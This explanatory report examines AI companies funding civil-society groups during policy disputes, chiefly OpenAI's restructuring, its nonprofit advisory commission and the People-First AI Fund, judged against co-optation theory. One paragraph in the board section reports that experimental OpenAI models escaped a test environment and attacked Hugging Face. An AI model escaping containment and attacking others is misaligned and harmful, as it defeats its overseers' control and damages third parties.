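# AI company grants to and partnerships with civil-society groups during policy disputes

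## What does it mean for an AI company to fund a civil-society group?

AI companies give money, software and advisory roles to civil-society groups, which are organisations outside government and business, such as charities, unions, advocacy groups, community organisations and nonprofit newsrooms. Companies have long supported such groups, but support from AI companies has become contentious because many of the recipients, or their close allies, are in dispute with the same companies over new laws or the companies' legal structure.

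OpenAI is the clearest example. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had spent most of the year fighting. In December its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 community nonprofits. The company had also subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits, some of them coalition members. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted their internal communications about organising and funding, and was looking for ties to Elon Musk, the co-founder who had sued it. Advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation. PICO California, a faith-based organising network in the coalition, received one of the grants, and its director said it would stay active in the coalition.

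So within a few months OpenAI was both funding and fighting the same circle of organisations. Its board chair, Bret Taylor, describes the giving as a natural result of the company's success, since its nonprofit can give away more as the business becomes more valuable. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity and belongs to the coalition, calls the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Either could be right about the foundation and still wrong about a particular grant. Much depends on the kind and terms of the support a group receives.

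### The forms support takes

The forms differ mainly in who picks the recipient and who decides what work the money pays for.

| Form | Example | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-call grant | OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, to more than 200 community nonprofits | $40.5 million | December 2025 |
| Directed grant | OpenAI to the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms | $5 million | July 2023 |
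| Research grant | OpenAI's programme for studies of AI harms | $2 million | Late 2025 |
| Gift to an advocacy group | Anthropic to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation | $20 million (first gift) | February 2026 |
| Company-created coalition | OpenAI to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition in California | $10 million pledged | January 2026 |
| Joint programme | National Academy for AI Instruction: the American Federation of Teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | $23 million over five years | July 2025 |
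| Free tools | OpenAI software credits for the American Journalism Project and its newsrooms | Up to $5 million in credits | July 2023 |
| Advisory seat | OpenAI's nonprofit commission | A seat, not a grant | Spring 2025 |

A funder can hold an open call, publishing its criteria and letting any eligible group apply, or it can approach a recipient it has chosen with a directed grant. Either kind of grant can be unrestricted, as the People-First grants were, meaning the recipient may spend the money on any part of its lawful work. A research grant is usually tied to a specific question, which the company may have written. Some critics of OpenAI's $2 million programme called it "grantwashing", meaning small research grants that improve a company's image and leave its harms unstudied, though The Chronicle of Philanthropy found other observers who welcomed it.

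A gift to an advocacy group pays for lobbying or campaigning, so the company and the group normally agree on at least some policy beforehand. In a company-created coalition, the company starts or funds the organisation itself, and other groups let it use their names. In a joint programme, a company and an established organisation run something together, such as training for teachers, and the partner gives the company access to members it could not easily reach alone. Free tools cost the company less than their list price and may tie the recipient to one supplier. An advisory seat gives its holder access to decision-makers. OpenAI's commission, whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, gave nonbinding guidance on the company's charitable assets and disbanded after it reported.

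One deal can combine several of these. The American Journalism Project appears twice in the table because OpenAI gave it both cash and software credits. The giving also changes over time. In January 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's website listed two areas for an initial commitment of $25 billion: health and what it calls AI resilience (technical work on AI's risks). By the autumn it listed a third priority, "Civil Society and Philanthropy". Support for community groups, which began as a single fund during a legal dispute, had become a standing programme.

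### What the legal forms allow

US tax law determines much of what a recipient may do with company money. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not support or oppose candidates for office and may lobby only within limits. By default, lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of its activities, which is a vague test. A charity can instead choose a spending limit that rises with its size but never exceeds $1 million a year. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so asking an attorney general to enforce existing law doesn't count. Dozens of charities, including large grant-making foundations, could therefore campaign against OpenAI's restructuring without that work counting towards their lobbying limits. They can do much less when the dispute is over a bill.

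Every 501(c)(3) is either a public charity or a private foundation. A public charity normally gets its income from many sources, or qualifies automatically because of the work it does, such as running a school or hospital. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, so the law restricts it more. Most private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and the tax code penalises them for any lobbying. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the payout rule does not apply to it.

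A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt advocacy organisation. It may lobby freely and do some election work, so long as electing candidates is not its main activity. Donors get no tax deduction, but the organisation can usually keep their names private. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without revealing their funders. According to its *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups and to super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) ahead of the 2026 midterms. That is over four times the December round of community grants. The figure needs some care because it combines gifts from companies and individuals, and includes donors who disagree about how much regulation they want. Donors to a 501(c)(4)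 can also choose to disclose their gifts, as Anthropic did when it gave to Public First Action.

A company can also give through a limited liability company (LLC) that it owns. An LLC is an ordinary business with no tax exemption to protect, so it can make grants, buy shares, lobby and pay political groups from the same account. It has no minimum payout and doesn't have to file a public tax return listing its recipients. Outsiders learn of a grant only if the company or the recipient mentions it, or if another law, such as a campaign-finance law, requires disclosure.

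### OpenAI's restructuring and the coalition against it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. By early 2025 that nonprofit owned and governed a for-profit arm, OpenAI Global, LLC, and the company wanted a structure more familiar to investors. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI also needed the consent of the attorney general of California, who supervises charitable assets in the state, and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. The company first explored ending nonprofit control, then dropped the idea in May 2025. In October both attorneys general approved a revised plan, with conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose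 directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit received about 26% of its equity. The nonprofit also holds a special share, Class N stock, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The nonprofit's assets are worth roughly $130 billion on paper, nearly all of it from its equity stake.

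The coalition that contested all this is called Eyes on OpenAI and has more than 60 members. It formed around a petition led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) dates the petition to 9 April 2025. The signers included foundations, unions such as the California Teamsters' public affairs council, and civic groups such as Color of Change. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, they wanted the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits.

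The model came from California, where the state made nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s leave their charitable wealth behind in new foundations, each with its own governance. The California Wellness Foundation and the California Endowment came out of those deals, and both backed the campaign over OpenAI. OpenAI disagreed with the whole premise. It told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (15 May 2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

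How much the coalition won is debatable. It kept up the pressure in September 2025, when advocates urged both attorneys general to reject the plan to give the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion (San Francisco Examiner, *Why advocates say OpenAI’s $100B nonprofit plan is a bad deal*, 2025). In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition calls itself "one of the driving forces" behind the state's investigation and credits that investigation with OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in charge. That is plausible, but former employees were also campaigning against the conversion, and Musk was suing to stop it. The demand for independence clearly failed, because the nonprofit's wealth remains tied to the company and the two boards overlap almost entirely.

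Coalition members still dispute whether the nonprofit received fair value. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, write that no independent appraiser confirmed that a 26% stake was fair value for what the nonprofit gave up. They add that the attorney general's office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Both lead organisations in the coalition, so theirs is an advocate's account. The dispute has continued past October 2025, so OpenAI's grants to community groups since then were made during it.

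### What co-optation means

Critics often call company funding co-optation. The word can be used merely as an insult, so it needs a definition by which one could, in principle, tell whether a funded group has been co-opted.

The classic account of co-optation is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had created this federal agency in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop a poor farming region, and its leaders said they would work through local institutions. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to ward off a threat to the organisation. In what he called formal co-optation, an organisation that needs legitimacy or administrative help gives outsiders visible posts and some of the responsibility for its decisions, but keeps the power to make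 them. In informal co-optation, the organisation yields real influence to people strong enough to hurt it, usually without saying so in public. The TVA did this with the region's agricultural colleges and the farm lobby allied to them, and it ended up defending their interests against other federal agencies.

An advisory commission with no binding powers is an obvious candidate for the formal kind. The informal kind is easier to overlook in a debate about companies buying off critics, because here the group influences the company. A group with enough leverage may privately gain a real say over a company's position, and the public cannot tell whose position it has become.

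The sociologist William Gamson measured co-optation in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which scored 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 on two outcomes. Acceptance meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. New advantages meant that those people got what the group had been seeking. A group could win both, neither, or only one. Gamson called new advantages without acceptance preemption, and acceptance without new advantages co-optation. Only five of the 53 groups were co-opted. Because the sample ends in 1945, it cannot show how often AI companies co-opt groups, but the low number is a reason not to presume that a critic who gets a meeting or funding has been co-opted.

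This report follows Gamson in using "co-optation" to mean that a company gives critics recognition, money or a seat but changes little or nothing about what it does. "Cooperation" means that the group wins a real concession and stays free to oppose the company. Some cases will fit neither definition, such as when a group wins a real concession but gives up its freedom to criticise the company in return.

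Gamson's scheme is awkward to apply to grants, because a grant counts as a new advantage only if the group was fighting for money. In a dispute over a child-safety bill, it clearly is not. In the fight over OpenAI's structure, it partly was, because the coalition wanted the company's charitable wealth to go to nonprofits serving the public, and $40.5 million did go to such nonprofits. But the petitioners had asked for independent bodies to hold the assets, which is different from, and much more than, a grant from a foundation that shares nearly all its directors with the company.

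*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) describes further problems with the two measures that have led researchers to drop or modify them. A group with sweeping goals may fail to get its programme and still win a great deal for its constituents. People may also gain something that the group campaigned for but did not cause, and a benefit may be a one-off symbolic gesture meant to reassure bystanders. Many researchers now ask what lasting benefit reached the whole constituency, whether or not it matched the original demand. They have also lost interest in acceptance, because democratic governments routinely recognise protest groups. A company is not expected to recognise its critics and can simply ignore them, so acceptance is still a useful measure here.

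Some scholars also argue that a powerful institution often should not want to co-opt anyone. *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* (Holdo and Bengtsson) points out that contenders who have been absorbed stop looking credible and independent, and so become politically irrelevant. Their approval is then worth little to the institution. If it needs legitimacy from outside, it does better to keep its partners visibly free. *Power Games* (Holdo 2020) argues that this can hold even for elites who care only about staying in power. Holdo's main case, described in *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism*, is the city of Rosario in Argentina, which let residents decide how to use scarce city funds after a financial crisis had wrecked public trust. He finds that co-opting the participants would have defeated the purpose.

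The argument about Rosario applies only partly to AI companies. A city government needs its residents' trust for as long as it governs, whereas a company facing a ruling or a vote may need its critics to be quiet for only a few months. If the critics' credibility suffers afterwards, they bear most of the loss. The argument applies better to a company that expects to deal with regulators for decades.

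Co-optation can also happen gradually. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows the American community mediation movement, which arose in the late 1970s to settle disputes outside the courts and became entangled with them over a quarter of a century. The study divides that process into four stages. A group that looks independent in the first year of a grant may look different in the fifth, so any judgment about its independence needs to specify the period it covers.

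### Five tests

These ideas lead to five questions that an outsider can try to answer from public evidence. The first and third matter most and come directly from the definitions of cooperation and co-optation. The other three help show whether an arrangement that looks free really is.

1. Did the company change its conduct? The change might be to a product, a contract, its legal structure or its position on a bill. It counts if it brings the group's constituents a lasting benefit, even one the group did not ask for. It counts for less if a lawsuit or an attorney general would have forced it anyway.

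2. Do the company and the recipient disclose the money? Timing matters as much as the fact. Disclosure that arrives after legislators or allied groups have relied on the recipient's word comes too late for them to discount it.

3. Can the recipient oppose the funder? The grant agreement gives part of the answer, since it may restrict advocacy or criticism. The rest lies in behaviour, because a group may practise self-censorship, holding back criticism to protect present or hoped-for funding without anyone asking it to. A recipient that has publicly opposed its funder since taking the money offers better evidence than any clause.

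4. Who chose the agenda? Someone decided what the commission would discuss, what the researchers would study or what the coalition's bill would contain. If the company decided, and the group joined afterwards, Selznick's appearance of shared power is the likelier description.

5. Could the recipient survive losing the grant? The share of its yearly income that comes from the company is the best single indicator, along with whether other funders could fill the gap. PICO California's grant was $450,000. A sum like that might be a modest supplement for a statewide network and most of the payroll for a neighbourhood group.

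## What did OpenAI's nonprofit commission ask for, and what happened to its advice?

OpenAI consulted community groups in California through a five-person commission several months before it made its first People-First grants. The members came from labour, philanthropy and politics, and had 90 days to advise the nonprofit's board. OpenAI named them on 15 April 2025. The petition asking California's attorney general to halt the restructuring was dated six days earlier. At the time, OpenAI was still exploring a structure that would end the nonprofit's control of the business.

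### The members and their brief

Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, convened the commission. Its best-known member was Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962. Monica Lozano had published *La Opinión*, the country's largest Spanish-language newspaper, and chaired the University of California's governing board. Robert Ross, a doctor by training, had run the California Endowment for more than two decades. Jack Oliver was a lawyer and, according to Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025), a longtime Republican fundraiser.

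Zingale had also worked as a senior vice president at the California Endowment, a foundation created through the health-insurer conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI's opponents wanted the state to follow the precedent set by those conversions. So OpenAI had picked two people well placed to know what California once demanded of nonprofits that turned commercial.

OpenAI (2025) asked the advisers to guide community engagement, collect ideas from people working in health, science, education and public services, and submit findings within 90 days. It said twice in the announcement that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". But the dispute was about whether the nonprofit would still be in charge of the company, and OpenAI did not ask the advisers about that.

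### Three months of listening

The commissioners held seven community sessions, in places such as the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles and the farming counties of the Central Valley, and invited written submissions. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reports that more than 500 people and 100 organisations took part, and that those organisations represent over 7 million Americans. It does not explain how it calculated the last figure, which presumably adds together the memberships of unions and other large bodies.

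The list of participants includes the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, which led the petition, along with TechEquity and Economic Security Project Action, so OpenAI's organised opponents got a hearing. The list also includes the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the United Farm Workers and the California Endowment, so some commissioners were hearing from organisations they had founded or run. Most of the participants were Californian. The commissioners said they had started where their own roots were deepest. That was reasonable for a three-month exercise, but it also suited OpenAI, which needed California's consent.

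Zingale told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that the group had decided early on to have no contact with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to stay independent. The commissioners did meet senior researchers at the company and came away impressed. They also recorded doubts about their own process from some communities that had seen too much symbolic inclusion before, and complaints from participants of many kinds that consultation tends to come after the decisions.

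That complaint was accurate on the largest question. In early May, about three weeks after naming the commissioners, OpenAI dropped the idea of ending nonprofit control. The Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had both been reviewing the plans since 2024. OpenAI had already promised to keep nonprofit control when the commissioners endorsed it in July.

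### What the commissioners recommended

The commission's report, *Toward a People-First Future in the Age of Intelligence*, is dated 16 July 2025 and contains ten recommendations, along with much other advice.

The commissioners argued that AI is "too consequential" for private interests alone to govern. They did not state outright in any of their ten recommendations that the nonprofit must keep control of the business, but they assumed it in their advice on governance, and Zingale made it his main message to the press. To keep the mission separate from commercial interests, they wanted directors whose highest loyalty was to the mission, strong conflict-of-interest rules, and guaranteed funding from the company. They also wanted OpenAI to treat supervision by the attorneys general as a permanent strength of its structure.

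The commissioners asked for less independence than the petitioners, who wanted independent nonprofits to hold the charitable assets. They called for "insulation from for-profit interference" but did not ask for two boards with different members. They were closer to the petitioners in asking for a fair valuation of the assets that OpenAI transferred to the nonprofit or left under its control.

The commission's most concrete proposal was an emergency fund for community organisations that had lost philanthropic support. It wanted the nonprofit to launch the fund quickly, design it with community partners and avoid slow, opaque grant cycles. It did not specify an amount. It said the fund was a stopgap and could not replace the structural changes it wanted.

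Some of the advice concerns whether company money keeps its recipients quiet. The commissioners urged OpenAI's nonprofit to fund public-interest advocacy on AI, so that civil-society groups could "shape, contest, and co-govern" how others deploy the technology. They also wanted it to stop what they called appeasement, in which grantees copy a funder's language and measures to win its support. But the commissioners did not propose a grant clause to protect recipients who criticised OpenAI, or a separate body to choose the grantees.

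On transparency, they suggested public dashboards of grants and plain-language annual accounts that would include the nonprofit's mistakes. Communities would have lasting ways to give feedback and register dissent, and the nonprofit would document how their input had changed its behaviour. Other proposals were more unusual:

- a rule that the nonprofit's executive leadership must remain human, which Zingale told the Associated Press was a serious recommendation;
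- term limits for staff who award grants, and periods in which staff would work inside community organisations;
- a trial "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural area where automation had displaced workers;
- money for theatre, music and other arts, which Huerta in particular had argued for.

It is hard to check whether OpenAI followed much of this advice, because the commissioners set no amounts or deadlines, did not say how many directors should be independent, and often wrote that the nonprofit "could" or "may" do something. That wording made the report easier to welcome, but it also means OpenAI could do very little and still claim to have followed its spirit.

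OpenAI published the report with a short statement in which its board thanked the commissioners, called participants' contributions "valuable input" and promised to keep listening. The board did not accept or reject any particular recommendation. The commission then disbanded, leaving nobody responsible for following up on its advice.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

The fullest public check on OpenAI's later conduct comes from opponents of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign update by two advocacy nonprofits, reviews 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general in October 2025, several of which address the same issues as the commission's report. Because the campaign regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, its favourable findings deserve some extra weight. It rated five commitments as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more,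 mostly because it had seen no sign to the contrary.

The table compares the commission's main requests with what OpenAI had done by late 2026.

| What the commissioners wanted | What OpenAI did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Continued nonprofit control | The nonprofit kept control through its special class of stock | Adopted, but promised before the report |
| Lasting supervision by the attorneys general | OpenAI accepted their conditions, including regular meetings | Adopted |
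| A mission separate from commercial interests | Directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but most nonprofit directors also sit on the company's board | Partly adopted |
| A fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets | The nonprofit received about 26% of the company; critics say no independent appraiser confirmed that this was fair | Unclear |
| Guaranteed resources for the nonprofit | The nonprofit holds a large stake, and the company promised free staff and services; the amount supplied is not public | Partly adopted |
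| Regular public reports on the mission | OpenAI agreed to publish one at least every year; none had appeared by September 2026 | Not adopted so far |
| An early fund for community groups | The nonprofit announced $40.5 million in grants in December 2025 and ran a second round in 2026 | Adopted |
| Independent safety research | The nonprofit set up an AI resilience programme under an OpenAI co-founder | Partly adopted |
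| A lasting community role in decisions | The attorneys general's conditions include no such role, and OpenAI has announced no community seat on the board | Unclear |
| A rule that a human must lead the nonprofit | The nonprofit had no chief executive at all by September 2026 | Unclear |

The first two rows overstate the commission's influence. OpenAI needed the attorneys general's consent regardless of what the commission wrote. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the nonprofit's continued control as part of the agreement, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes "extensive negotiations" behind the concessions. The commissioners may have strengthened the officials' negotiating position by saying publicly what the officials were saying in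 private, but it is difficult to argue that they had more influence than that.

Reporting is a fairer test of whether OpenAI followed the advice, because the company has no obvious commercial reason to delay it. The commissioners wanted regular public reports with evidence of progress towards the mission, and the attorneys general later secured a similar promise. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, a few weeks before the deadline, and none is known to have appeared since.

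The fund is the result the commission can most plausibly claim to have influenced, and OpenAI took the fund's name from the report's title. The first grants came about five months after the report, which is slow for an emergency but quick for a foundation that had no full-time staff until the following March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, the foundation gave about $41 million in 2025 and held interests worth about $167 billion at the end of the year. Its grants were therefore about 0.025% of its holdings. That comparison is a little harsh, since the foundation had received its new stake only two months earlier and cannot spend shares like cash. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is still under 1% of those holdings.

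So OpenAI most visibly took up the part of the advice that the commissioners had called a stopgap. They had also hoped that the nonprofit would do more than fund charitable projects. But Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role. Even so, his description leaves out the nonprofit's oversight of the company, which includes the power to halt a model's release on safety grounds.

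### Who sits on the two boards

The commissioners wanted directors to put the mission first, and their ability to do so depends partly on which other boards they serve on. After the restructuring, only one member of the nonprofit's board, Zico Kolter, was not also a director of the company. Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The agreements with the attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second such member.

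OpenAI's first board appointments in 2026 did not help. In July, the company named David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both its nonprofit and company boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men run businesses that are substantial OpenAI customers.

On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second nonprofit-only director. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, which took part in the commission's consultation. He also joined the safety committee and may attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

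That left two of the nonprofit's 11 directors off the company's board, while the other nine sat on both. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, calls this the "bare minimum" and notes that OpenAI acted about six weeks before the deadline. The commissioners had asked for an independently written report card on OpenAI and its competitors by July 2026. This one came about three months after that date, from critics who were hardly neutral. A list of recent news on the OpenAI Foundation's website in late November showed no further board appointments.

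Defenders of the overlapping structure can point to Kolter's testimony in the Musk case that his committee had formally requested delays to model releases twice and had met no resistance. That is evidence that the nonprofit can restrain the company. Christiano's appointment also adds someone who knows the technical subject and takes catastrophic risks seriously. But the two independent directors are both AI researchers chosen for a safety role, and neither represents the communities that the commission consulted. They are also outnumbered nine to two in any vote of the full board.

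The arrangement became harder to defend in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the safety committee had dedicated staff or that anyone had told it about earlier failures. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses both the foundation and the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Those are allegations, but the complaint shows that the state's supervision, which the commissioners called a strength, has become adversarial.

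### The commission on Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* gave planners a way to describe exercises like this one. Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, had watched federal programmes invite residents of poor neighbourhoods to take part in rebuilding, often without giving them any power over the result. Her ladder ranks participation on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens hold.

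On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to treat their attitudes as the problem. Arnstein did not count either as participation. She called the next three rungs tokenism. With informing, officials tell people what will happen. With consultation, people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. With placation, a few hand-picked citizens sit on a committee and give advice, but officials keep the right to judge it. Only the top three rungs give citizens power. In a partnership they negotiate decisions with the authorities, with delegated power they have the dominant say over a programme, and with citizen control they run it.

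The commission belongs on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation, because OpenAI sought its views but was free to ignore them and gave it no part in what followed. It could be placed on the fifth, placation, since OpenAI hand-picked the commissioners much as officials fill a placatory committee. But members of such a committee usually keep their seats long enough to object when officials ignore their advice, and the commissioners' seats ended with their report. The people who spoke at the listening sessions were plainly on the fourth rung too, and some of them wanted a larger role. Participants in Southern California said that OpenAI should help communities to "meaningfully govern" how it distributes resources, which Arnstein would class as at least a partnership.

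The ladder fits a city better than a company. Residents can claim a share in public decisions because the government is theirs, whereas a business does not normally owe its critics a vote. OpenAI's case is in between, because the commission was advising a charity that holds its assets for the public's benefit. A higher rung is also not better for every decision. It is sensible to let a community majority choose local grants, but doubtful that a majority should judge whether a model with dangerous hacking abilities is ready for release.

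### Two readings of the exercise

Press coverage questioned the commission's purpose within two days of the appointments. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, suggested that the commission might have more to do with winning public support for freeing the business from the nonprofit than with philanthropy. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* took a similar view in its title. The circumstances were consistent with this reading, since California's attorney general and one other were reviewing the plan, and OpenAI chose advisers whom California's unions and foundations already trusted. It then asked them to advise on philanthropy, which avoided the issue under review.

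The commissioners' behaviour is the best reply to the charge that OpenAI had neutralised them. They went beyond their brief to discuss control of the company, listened to the people campaigning against it, and publicly backed nonprofit control and continued state supervision. Ross later criticised OpenAI's subpoenas of nonprofits. He has described the company as caught in a struggle between its mission and profit, a view consistent with both the presence of sincere people inside OpenAI and the subpoenas.

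Both readings can be right, since one concerns OpenAI's motives and the other the commissioners' conduct. It follows from Holdo and Bengtsson's argument that a company under review gains more from advisers who remain free to disagree. By July, that freedom also posed little risk to OpenAI. The company had already conceded to the attorneys general that the nonprofit would keep control, and the commissioners' more demanding ideas, such as a real community role in governance, could not be enforced.

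On governance, the commission comes close to co-optation in Gamson's sense, because OpenAI gave the commissioners recognition but made few changes beyond those the attorneys general were already requiring. The grants are a better result, because community organisations received money that they might not otherwise have had, and that the commissioners had asked for.

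## Who gets money from the People-First AI Fund, and on what terms?

The People-First AI Fund is the OpenAI Foundation's grant programme for community nonprofits. It began as the commission's proposal for emergency support. OpenAI promised $50 million for it in July 2025, and by October 2026 the Foundation had awarded $100 million in three rounds. Two rounds were open calls, and the board picked the recipients of the other.

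### Eligibility and application

OpenAI opened the first call for applications on 8 September 2025 and closed it a month later. The rules in *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) limited applicants to public charities that worked mainly in the United States and had annual budgets under $10 million. OpenAI said it would mostly consider groups with budgets above $500,000. Each group could apply once. OpenAI would not consider groups that planned to regrant the money (pass it on to others) or fiscally sponsored projects, which operate under another charity's tax status. Two days into the call, it added that programmes and departments inside larger institutions could not apply either, however small their own budgets were.

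These rules suit small, established local charities. They do not mention AI policy, but they exclude many of the groups that campaign on AI. A 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation is ineligible because of its legal form, a university policy centre is ineligible because it belongs to a larger institution, and new campaign groups are often ineligible because they start out under fiscal sponsorship. There is no sign that OpenAI wrote the rules to exclude these groups. Other funders use similar rules to keep applications manageable.

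The application form had four short questions, and applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI asked for work in one of three areas: AI literacy, economic opportunity, and "community innovation", in which residents help decide how local services use AI.

The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000 from the fund, a tenth of its annual budget. Its director, Lindsey Nova, told the Associated Press that she was shocked to be chosen, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The orchestra had proposed to explore two apps, one of which would record rehearsals and mark when the conductor gave notes, but the grant is unrestricted, so it does not have to build either.

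### Who makes the final choice

OpenAI has outlined the first selection process. Daniel Zingale, who had convened the commission, helped turn its advice into a working fund. His team reviewed the applications with outside grant-making experts, advisers and members of the commission. OpenAI says people read every application in a multi-step, independent process, and a shortlist then went to the Foundation's board for final consideration. The Associated Press reported that the board made the final decisions. At that time, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

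Outside experts narrowed the field, and people who also run the company made the final decision. OpenAI has not said whether these directors added names to the shortlist or removed any, and it did not name the experts or publish their scores, so the board could have removed a few awkward names without the public knowing. But if it simply approved the shortlist, the fund was more independent in practice than its rules suggest.

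The process also raises a possible conflict of interest unrelated to OpenAI's business. Members of the commission helped review the applications, and the Dolores Huerta Foundation, founded by commissioner Dolores Huerta, won a grant. The foundation is a well-known community organisation and could have won on merit, but OpenAI did not say which commissioners took part or whether Huerta stayed out of the decision on her own foundation.

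Less is public about who read the applications in 2026, by which time the Foundation had hired staff of its own.

### The three rounds in figures

The table sets each round against the Foundation's interests in OpenAI, which were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

| Round | Total | Recipients | Average grant | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call, December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 | $195,000 | 0.024% |
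| Board-directed, June 2026 | $9.5 million | 6 | $1.6 million | 0.006% |
| Open call, October 2026 | $50 million | 163 | $307,000 | 0.030% |

OpenAI counted nearly 3,000 applicants in 2025, while the Associated Press reported more than 3,000. By either count, about 7% succeeded. No applicant total for 2026 was found, so the success rates for the two years cannot be compared.

Grants vary widely in size. PICO California's was five times the size of the orchestra's. The Foundation's published list for 2025 names the grantees and the states they work in but gives no amounts, so the size of a grant becomes public only when a recipient or a reporter mentions it. In 2026 the maximum grant was 10% of a group's annual operating budget, according to The Grant Brief (2026), a newsletter for grant-seekers. Given the fund's limits on applicants' budgets, the smallest eligible group could therefore receive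 at most $50,000 and the largest close to $1 million. An average grant of $307,000 implies that the typical winner had a budget of at least $3 million, well above the minimum.

The first round made up almost all of the Foundation's giving in 2025. The nonprofit started that year with only about $14 million on hand, according to its 2025 tax filing, as reported by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of the money it gave must therefore have reached it during the year.

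### Who the recipients are

The count below sorts the 208 groups on OpenAI's 2025 list by type, though only roughly. Each group is in one category, based on its name, OpenAI's description if there is one, and what the group is generally known for. Libraries count as cultural bodies. Services include schooling, job training, health, housing, small-business support and help for other nonprofits.

| Type | Number | Share | Examples |
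|---|---|---|---|
| Service providers | about 130 | 63% | Franklin Food Bank; Camai Community Health Center |
| Arts and cultural bodies | about 30 | 14% | Illinois Philharmonic Orchestra; Ephrata Public Library |
| Organisers and civic groups | about 18 | 9% | PICO California; Dolores Huerta Foundation |
| Policy and legal advocates | about 17 | 8% | Public Health Advocates; Youth Law Center |
| Newsrooms and other media | about 13 | 6% | Capital B News; Los Angeles Public Press |

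Someone else could easily put a dozen groups in different categories, because many organisers also provide services and several legal groups both represent clients and lobby. The main result would still hold, because service providers outnumber organisers and advocates combined by more than three to one.

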